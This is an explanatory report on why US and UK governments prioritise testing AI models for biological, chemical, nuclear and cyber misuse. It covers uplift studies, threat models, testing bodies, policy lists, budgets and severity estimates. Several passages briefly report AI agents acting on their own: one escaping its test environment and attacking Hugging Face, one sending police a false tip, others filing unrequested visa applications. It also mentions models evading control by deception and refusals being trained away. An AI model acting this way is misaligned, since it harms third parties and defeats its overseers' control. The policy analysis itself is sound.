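# Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse of AI: why governments test for these threats first

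## The four kinds of attack and the bodies that test AI for them

AI misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system. Governments that test advanced AI models, chiefly the United States and the United Kingdom, first check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber attack. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions in plain language, write software and, increasingly, work through long computer tasks without a person directing each step. Much of what makes them useful to a chemistry student or a network engineer would also help a poisoner or a thief.

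Misuse does not include harm that an AI system causes on its own. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), mentions an AI agent (a model set up to take actions as well as answer questions) that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was misuse if somebody told the agent to do it, and a failure of the system if nobody did.

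### What an attacker needs, and how far the harm spreads

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are known together as CBRN. Nuclear and radiological devices work quite differently, but they count as one kind of attack here because the same US agency tests models for both. With cyberattacks added, there are four kinds.

The National Academies and the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, in *Biological Attack*, define a biological attack as the intentional release of a pathogen (an agent that causes disease) or a biotoxin (a poison that a living organism produces). The target may be people, livestock or crops. An attack on livestock or crops could stop a country's exports of the affected animal or plant almost immediately. How far the harm spreads depends mostly on whether the disease is contagious, a distinction that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council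 made in *Countering Bioterrorism* (2002). Some agents pass from person to person and could spread worldwide, as influenza does. Others, such as anthrax, can kill the people who are exposed but generally spread no further, though anthrax spores may stay in a place and cause harm long after the release. Unlike most weapons, a contagious pathogen may therefore cause damage that bears no relation to the amount the attacker started with. The attacker needs a starting organism, laboratory equipment of the kind used in hospitals and universities, and considerable practical skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. A small group with the right members might be able to carry out an attack.

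Chemical weapons harm people by poisoning them. Unlike a contagious disease, a poison does not reproduce, so to hurt more people an attacker must have more of it and get it to them. The attacker needs knowledge of chemistry, ingredients that governments control with varying strictness, and somewhere to work without being poisoned. The harm is usually limited to one building or district, and most of it occurs within hours or days.

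A nuclear weapon releases the energy of the atomic nucleus in an explosion that can destroy a city. The general physics is in textbooks, but the weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce. Producing either takes industrial facilities, and states keep the material under guard. A skilled individual with a computer cannot get around these obstacles, and past programmes have employed large numbers of specialists over years. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is easier to obtain because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources. An attack would probably cause contamination, fear and an expensive clean-up, but far fewer deaths than a nuclear explosion.

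A cyberattack is an attack on or through computer systems. The crime, as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes it, is to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". An attack takes no special material and hardly any equipment. The usual obstacle is a lack of expertise or of enough hours of expert work. The harm can cross borders in minutes and reach every machine with the same flaw, but most of it is lost money, stolen data and interrupted services. An attack endangers lives when the machines run a hospital, a water supply or a power grid.

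These differences affect how much AI could help an attacker. A language model can supply knowledge and do work that happens on a computer, but it cannot supply materials such as plutonium. Its help would probably matter most where know-how is scarce, as in cyberattacks and some parts of biology, and least for nuclear weapons, where know-how is only one obstacle among several. But a nuclear explosion or a pandemic could kill far more people than all but a very few cyberattacks. Ranking these threats therefore requires weighing the size of the harm against how much AI changes its likelihood, and people who agree on the facts can still rank them differently.

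### How testers describe the problem

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose forty people who have never mended a bicycle each have an afternoon to fix one with slipping gears. Twenty may ask an AI model for help, and the other twenty may use a search engine. If thirteen people in the first group succeed and eight in the second, the uplift is five people in twenty, or 25 percentage points.

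This harmless example shows most of the difficulties. A model that explained gears perfectly would give no uplift if the people with the search engine did just as well. The uplift would be different for professional mechanics than for beginners, and probably lower. If both groups failed because nobody had a feel for cable tension, the study would have found tacit knowledge that the model could not pass on, which is worth knowing. The groups are also so small that, even if the model made no difference, a gap of five or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five.

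The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI for the British government, plans comparisons of this sort for cyberattacks. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, the institute would measure how many cyber tasks less skilled people can complete with access to AI models, and compare them with people who have only the internet. For ordinary crime, the institute assumes that criminals already have access to the dark web (the part of the internet that needs special software to reach). The choice of baseline matters because uplift is smaller when people are assumed to have more resources without AI.

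Testers need a threat model to decide which tasks to set. A threat model describes who would attack, their aim and resources, the steps they would take, and where AI would help. For example, the worry that criminals might use AI to hack hospitals becomes a threat model when someone specifies a gang of four who want a ransom and have money but no programmers, then works out which stages of the job they can't do today. The AI Security Institute takes roughly this approach in its cyber work. It identifies scenarios that could do significant harm, defines the capabilities a model would need to make them possible, and estimates how expert a person would have to be to get those capabilities out of the model. Testers need this analysis to judge risk from a test score, because even a large improvement at a stage that wasn't holding the attackers back would not help them.

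Testers often cannot set the dangerous task itself, such as having volunteers work with a lethal virus. They use a proxy test instead, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as routine laboratory work on an organism that makes nobody ill. For cyberattacks the usual proxy is a cyber range, a closed imitation of a computer network where an attack damages nothing real. The AI Security Institute planned ranges that resemble company networks and the systems that control industrial equipment. With every proxy, testers have to argue that the results apply to the real task, because the harmless organism may be easier to handle and the imitation network may have no defenders watching it.

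Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking who holds an account. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with the US government to build a classifier for nuclear questions, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing it told worrying nuclear conversations from innocent ones with 96% accuracy. Anthropic points out that an over-cautious system might turn away a student with nuclear engineering coursework, while a lax one could help someone who intends harm. Because safeguards can block help that a model is able to give, a tester may want to measure either what the model can do or what a user can get out of it.

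### Why governments do the testing

AI companies test their own products, but the argument for involving governments starts with secrecy. Testers need to know the right answers to grade a model's responses, and the people who know them for nuclear weapons mostly work for the state. Anthropic says information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has trouble evaluating the risk alone. Wendin Smith, then an official at the US nuclear security agency, told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

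Secrecy complicates cooperation between governments and companies even when both want it. A government expert who tells a company which answers were correct confirms secret information. When Anthropic and the agency built the nuclear classifier, the agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic says they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts the agency supplied, so that neither had to share its confidential material with the other.

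The law also limits how developers can check a model's answers. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and a company could not lawfully make a nerve agent to test a model's instructions for one. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government interprets it as covering even information that a private person works out independently. A developer can therefore question its model about these weapons and still have no lawful or safe way to find out whether the answers would work.

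This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks. A developer can run the attack code on its own isolated machines and observe the results. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos, a model good at finding unknown software flaws, over its own fears of misuse. A government adds knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate and which networks are most critical to the country. That knowledge can improve a company's judgement of cyber risks, whereas in the nuclear case the company may be unable to judge the risks at all.

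The remaining argument for government testing is that the developer earns the revenue from a new model, while an epidemic would harm people who had never heard of the product. The developer has some reason to test, but less than the public would like, and it may be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which a US government agency crash-tests before publishing the results. Independent private firms could test AI instead, but the same article notes that AI companies can limit what these firms see and can stop using them.

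### The testing bodies

The most visible US body doing this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its work carries the name CAISI.

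NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as AI companies' main point of contact in government and the lead on unclassified evaluations. The center is small for this job, with a budget that the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026, the AP reported that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Some of its staff had begun to report informally to the White House, which critics see as a threat to its independence and others see as a way to gain influence and money.

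CAISI also chairs the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which exists because no single agency has expertise in all these weapons. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates it to November 2024 and lists the founding members as the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests together and run joint exercises in which experts play the attacker.

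The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the American nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *AI* gives the NNSA the lead in testing advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026 its director has decided which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capability is above a classified threshold. The NSA uses models as well as examining them. Its deputy director told a conference in August 2026 that the agency wants access to all the models, and Defense One cites reporting that it already uses a version of Mythos experimentally to test military defences and look for weaknesses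 in other countries' networks. The NSA also has a Super Intelligence Security Center, described on its page of that name, which has the separate task of protecting AI systems from attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023 and calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and Britain's defence science agencies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It publishes a fair amount about its cyber work, including a set of more than 80 automated tests, but much less about biology and chemistry.

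The AI Security Institute chooses its research partly because a government-backed organisation is best placed to provide the solution. This is a sensible way to divide up work, but it does not show that a nerve agent is a more pressing danger than fraud, mass persuasion or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. People also argue for testing for these other dangers, which compete for the same few testers. Testing for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks first therefore needs a separate justification.

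## How governments chose these categories

The categories come from a series of official documents over three years, not from a single ranking of AI's dangers. Officials wrote the lists for different purposes, such as deciding which companies must report to the government, dividing work among agencies, or assigning duties to a new office. A category may therefore be missing from a list only because another agency was already responsible for it.

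### The official lists

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automate the search for software flaws and the attacks that exploit them, or evade human control by deception. The order's introduction also mentioned fraud, discrimination, disinformation and job losses, which the definition left out.

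A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Someone with a copy of a finished model can often modify it for a few hundred dollars and, in the process, train it to stop refusing requests.

Biden's executive order set the strictest reporting threshold for biological models. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The threats listed in the order also varied according to who had to do the work. Developers had to share the results of any tests they had run on whether a model helped non-state groups get biological weapons, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events,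 or copied itself. That list left out chemical and nuclear weapons, but Biden told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and for dangers to infrastructure and energy supplies.

Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for a report on AI and CBRN weapons. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in April 2024 and released it in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), officials warned of "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* notes that they were also worried about weaknesses in American biological and chemical security rules and in their enforcement. The report was meant to cover all four kinds of weapon, but CDO Magazine's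 *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) describes its focus as chemical and biological.

In an October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, Biden told the Commerce Department to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* mentions chemical weapons and biosecurity as part of this work. Commerce's testing also included cybersecurity and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. A month later NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce to carry out the memorandum, with a longer list of areas to test that included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

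President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department said the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not say what made a risk demonstrable (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

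The White House published its AI Action Plan the next month. Its section on testing advanced models for national security risks, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed, covers cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons (the E stands for explosives). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published the same month, has a similar list. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most capable models for CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

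Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The testing provisions in the White House's text of the order cover only cyber capabilities. On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group decided to commission a study from the president's science advisers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House account, which lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other, unnamed concerns.

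| Date | Document | Categories named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded January 2025) | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; evasion of human control | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health, partly because non-experts could do more |
| April 2024 (public in June) | US Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN | CBRN, with most attention to chemical and biological | AI may help hostile people plan and carry out attacks |
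| October 2024 | US National Security Memorandum on AI | For Commerce: cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy. For Energy: nuclear | Protection against deliberate misuse and accidents |
| November 2024 | TRAINS announcement | Radiological and nuclear; chemical and biological; cyber; critical infrastructure; conventional military; "and more" | Keeping the American lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology |
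| June 2025 | CAISI's remit | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples | The risks are "demonstrable" |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Cyberattacks; CBRN and explosives | The most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess "systemic" risks |
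| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber only | Protecting government and private computer systems |
| October 2026 | Study for the US Super Intelligence Force | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; model control and accountability | To evaluate these and other concerns |

### What changed between the lists

Nuclear and radiological weapons were on the TRAINS list in November 2024 but were not among the examples in CAISI's remit seven months later. The omission probably wasn't a demotion. The Commerce Department introduced its examples with "such as", CAISI handles only unclassified evaluations, and the Department of Energy had already taken charge of nuclear risk. The three examples also match the work that Biden's memorandum gave to Commerce, except that they leave out system autonomy. The Action Plan, published within weeks of Lutnick's announcement, included nuclear and radiological weapons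 again.

One could more easily argue that officials have become less worried about these weapons and chemical ones since then, because the White House named neither among the subjects of the October 2026 study. But the science advisers may also look at other concerns, and ministers or presidents who request a study after a frightening summer will naturally focus it on what frightened them.

Biology has remained one of the categories throughout. The Action Plan, in Ernest Chiang's copy, has a heading on testing advanced models and a separate one titled "Invest in Biosecurity". It has no separate headings for chemical or nuclear weapons.

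Cyber is the only category that has gained its own testing process. Under the 2026 order, developers may volunteer their models for the NSA's classified assessment. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model with strong cyber capabilities. That requirement was much firmer than the order's voluntary process, and it is good evidence that officials regarded the cyber danger as immediate. Still, the order did not cancel CAISI's work on biology and chemistry.

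The US government dropped control of models from its lists and later restored it. Biden's order included evasion of human control, and his memorandum included system autonomy, but the Commerce Department mentioned neither in June 2025. By October 2026, the White House had listed model control alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Several incidents that had occurred by then are the most likely explanation for the change, because the officials responsible for it kept referring to them. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited the visa case when he explained why the Force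 was considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk.

### Official reasons and other people's explanations

The official reasons are brief. The most common is that AI could let people do what used to require an expert. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Homeland Security office behind the 2024 report, said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors" (*GZERO's How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*). This is a reason to worry about weapons, but it does not show that they should come before fraud, where AI also lowers the barriers and there are far more criminals. Neither Biden's order nor Lutnick's statement compares the expected harm from each danger.

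Others have therefore had to work out why governments chose these categories, and existing law may be part of the explanation. Governments had agreed to ban or restrict these weapons long before language models existed, so a tester doesn't have to persuade anyone that helping to make a nerve agent is wrong. The law also affected what Biden could demand. He made developers report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Weapons and cyberattacks fit that purpose much better than discrimination or job losses would have. The Congressional Research Service similarly compares models with strong cyber capabilities to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics that states already control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses.

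But fraud is illegal too, so law cannot be the whole explanation. The existing agencies probably mattered more. The TRAINS categories closely match the taskforce's founding members: the Department of Energy has nuclear laboratories, the NSA has hackers, and the National Institutes of Health have biologists. TRAINS is also the only list in the table that includes conventional military capabilities, and the simplest explanation is that the Department of Defense was a member. An agency can start testing soon if it already has the experts, secure buildings and legal powers. But choosing categories this way would lead a government to overlook a serious danger that no agency was responsible for.

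Political agreement is another possible explanation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said CAISI's survival reflected support from both parties, industry and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson has an interest in describing the work as popular. Carvao sees the same event as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, 2025).

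Carson and Carvao can both be right, because Carson is describing the institute's work and Carvao its purpose. Carson's account fits the record better on the choice of categories. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day, and within six months his officials had adopted most of the order's weapons list. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* finds the plan's testing provision consistent with both CAISI's remit and Biden's memorandum. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise says that AI safety experts would recognise the plan's concepts, even though the administration avoids the phrase "AI safety".

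This kind of agreement makes the list durable, but it is weaker evidence that the list is correct. Politicians may agree on these dangers because no voter or company defends poison gas, whereas any attempt to test models for political persuasion would start a dispute about free speech.

### What "demonstrable" could mean

The Commerce Department's word "demonstrable" suggests that officials may also have chosen risks they could measure or prove. The word could mean at least three things: that AI has already contributed to harm, that someone has shown an AI system has the dangerous capability, or only that a test is possible.

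By "demonstrable", the department can't have meant that harm must already have occurred. In June 2025 it gave biological and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks, when there was no publicly known case of either injuring people with AI's help. For biological weapons, there still isn't one. Waiting for harm would also be useless against a contagious disease, because the harm that proved the risk might be a pandemic. Cyber misuse has now caused harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into a small number of organisations. The attack on Hugging Face also did damage, but it was not misuse in the sense used here, because no person had told the agents to carry it out.

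Demonstrated capability is a more reasonable standard, and AI's cyber capability easily meets it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said his government had used AI to find 500 "novel vulnerabilities" in the public sector (Paul, *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics*). In October 2026 AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and governments and companies around the world took sites offline for repairs. These searches were defensive, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Even so, an engineer can check each result on real software within hours or days.

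In biology, the evidence of a threat depends on the capability and the kind of AI. In a 2025 report on specialised tools that design or analyse proteins and genomes, the National Academies found that such tools could redesign toxins, with harm that would probably stay local, but could not design a new virus. The tools were also of limited use for making an existing pathogen more dangerous, and any design would still have to be physically produced, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. On this evidence, someone in early 2025 could have demonstrated a capability relevant to poisoning people, but not one that would start a pandemic.

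In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, made the stronger claim that language models could now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen (Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026)). This doesn't contradict the National Academies' findings, which covered different tools and an earlier year. Good guidance alone also doesn't produce a working weapon, and experiments are needed to show whether beginners can follow it in a laboratory.

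If "demonstrable" means only "testable", both categories qualify, because proxy tests exist for each. This meaning also helps explain why CAISI's examples left out nuclear weapons, since an agency limited to unclassified work could test very little of what matters about them. But many other risks would also qualify. Researchers can measure how well a model changes people's political opinions or how convincingly it imitates a bank, and the department listed neither.

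The capability meaning fits best, provided that it allows for partial evidence in biology. But the department probably didn't apply any strict standard. In the same statement, Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". "Demonstrable" was probably meant to reassure companies that CAISI would leave misinformation and distant speculation alone. That purpose didn't require an exact definition, and without one CAISI's directors can add or drop categories with little explanation. They would now find it hard to keep loss of control off the list. Since the summer of 2026 there have been real victims, a demonstrated capability and detailed investigations of how the agents behaved, so loss of control satisfies all of these meanings of "demonstrable", and more completely than biology does.

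### What Britain is paying for

Budgets offer a second sign of priority, because a government can put any number of dangers on a list but has to divide its money among them. In October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out. The trade association techUK counts more than £415 million of it as AI security (techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)):

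- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens;
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
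- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend networks.

Biology gets the largest share, about 40%, and the two cyber programmes together get about 31%. The gap may be smaller, or cyber may be ahead. The Budget on 28 October included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), though some of that may be the same money under another description. Most of the institute's £120 million is also hard to assign, because its staff test models for several dangers.

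The biosecurity money is also a poor measure of how much the government fears AI misuse. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work would be useful against natural outbreaks even if nobody misused AI. The Cabinet Office mentions that AI could make harmful work easier, but it gives at least as much attention to AI's benefits for medicine. A new laboratory may also need more money to get started than an addition to existing cyber programmes.

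OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models, with some computing power and technical support. This brings the lab's headline funding to £300 million, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The arrangement also makes the lab depend on two companies whose products are part of the reason it exists, although the Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation and will also work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research.

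The government's stated reason is largely economic. The Treasury argues that Britain will gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The PHP shutdowns made the cyber part of this argument easy to believe. They began on 22 October, two days before the announcement (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and took 32 British government services offline. Officials must have planned most of the package before then, so the shutdowns cannot explain how they divided the money.

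The package has no separate funding for countering chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. As in the United States, this may only be because other parts of the government already deal with them from their own budgets. The Budget does include £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents where AI agents go wrong, a danger that had just returned to the American list.

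## How the severity of each threat is judged

Governments have published lists and budgets, but no figures for the harm they expect from each kind of attack. The usual way to get such a figure is to multiply three numbers:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Severity is the harm an attack does if it succeeds. If attackers try four times a year, succeed one time in twenty and kill 30 people with each success, the expected harm is 4 × 0.05 × 30, or an average of six deaths a year. About four years in five would have no deaths, and most of the others would have 30.

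AI's contribution to a threat is the difference in expected harm with and without it. Expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. AI could increase any of the three, and a 50% rise in all of them would more than triple the expected harm. Defenders use AI too, so it could also reduce expected harm overall.

### An invented example

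Suppose there are two possible attacks. This example uses invented figures and combines the first two numbers into one chance of success per year. Attack A has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year and would kill 20 people. Attack B has a 0.1% chance and would kill a million. Without AI, the expected harm is two deaths a year from A and 1,000 from B.

Now suppose AI doubles the chance of A, to 20%, and raises the chance of B to 0.15%. That adds two expected deaths a year from A and 500 from B. AI helped the people planning A far more, since it doubled their chances, but B accounts for 250 times as many added deaths as A.

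But nobody could know B's probability this well. Past attacks can be used to estimate the probability of an attack that happens once a decade, but not one that happens once in a thousand years. If the true probability could be a hundred times higher or lower than 0.1%, and AI still raises it by half, the added harm from B is somewhere between 5 and 50,000 deaths a year.

B still ranks slightly above A at the bottom of this range. But if at that point B would kill 300,000 people instead of a million, the added harm falls to 1.5 deaths a year and A ranks higher. The wide range is a bigger problem for an official who has to set a budget than for one who only has to rank the two, because 5 deaths and 50,000 deaths would justify very different amounts of money.

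Averaging experts' guesses doesn't help much. If three put the added harm at 5, 500 and 50,000 deaths, the average is nearly 17,000, and almost all of it comes from the third guess. The first two experts could change their guesses tenfold and hardly affect the result.

Officials therefore have a formula but no agreed numbers to put into it. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), which drew on five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in deterring these weapons, still lists better ways of assessing risk among the research priorities. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the risk tiers it publishes there describe what a model can do and don't include probabilities.

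### Past attacks and accidents

The loss per success is the easiest of the three numbers to check because people have counted the damage from past attacks and accidents.

| Event | Deaths | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020 | About 5,500 people sought treatment; roughly 50 had severe injuries |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | 17 others fell ill; cost estimates run from about $320 million for decontamination to over $1 billion in all |
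| Goiânia radiation accident, Brazil, 1987 | 4 | 249 people had radioactive contamination; about 112,000 went through screening |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | None known | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 and 2021 | About 14.9 million, by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths | Trillions of dollars in lost output |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, carried out the Tokyo attack. The US Justice Department concluded that an army scientist had posted the anthrax letters. Goiânia was an accident in which scrap collectors took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. It is still the usual stand-in for a radiological attack, because no such attack has done comparable harm.

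The table includes the pandemic as an upper reference for biology, though no known attack has caused one. The 1918 influenza was worse and is commonly estimated to have killed 50 million people. For nuclear weapons, the reference would be Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people, approximately, had died by the end of 1945. The attacker was a state at war that had an enormous weapons programme.

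The totals differ so much mainly because some harms spread without further effort from the attacker. Sarin injured people who were in or near the trains, and those who treated them. Anthrax isn't contagious, but spores leaked from the sealed envelopes and killed two postal workers. NotPetya spread by itself from machine to machine. The American and British governments say Russian military intelligence released it in Ukraine, and within hours it had disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A contagious virus also spreads by itself, from person to person, and for longer.

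Severity also depends on whether anyone can stop the harm once it has begun. After the anthrax letters, health officials recommended a long course of antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores. The authorities in Goiânia took about two weeks to discover the contamination, but they could then locate it with instruments and remove it. NotPetya's victims rebuilt their systems over days or weeks, using backups where they had them. Health services began mass vaccination against Covid-19 about a year after scientists identified the virus, and millions of people had died by the end of the second year.

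Severity also depends on how much it costs to repeat an attack. Aum Shinrikyo needed trained chemists, a building and a good deal of money, and would have needed more of most of these for a second attack. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a cyber tool can be reused cheaply until victims fix the flaw it exploits, which many are slow to do. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that the malware WannaCry had used the month before, even though Microsoft had already issued a fix. Single incidents are therefore a poor guide to cyber harm, because a thousand attacks that each cause $10 million in damage do as much harm as one NotPetya.

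Finally, the table lists deaths in one column and money in another, so the threats can't be ranked until someone puts a dollar value on a death. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, NotPetya was equivalent to about 770 deaths, more than fifty times the death toll of the Tokyo attack. Someone who thinks that lost shipping and lost lives can't be compared would rank Tokyo above NotPetya, but both approaches would rank a pandemic above either attack.

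### Where laws and companies draw the line

Some lawmakers and AI companies have specified how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

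Besides harm of a certain size, the definition requires that the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would therefore seem to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a gang directs the model, though it covers expert help with a nerve agent. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

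New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold as California's law when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 concerned "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An amendment of March 2026 aligned the definition with California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, from the New York State Senate, specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage. California's figure also changed during drafting. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft that set it at more than 100 people.

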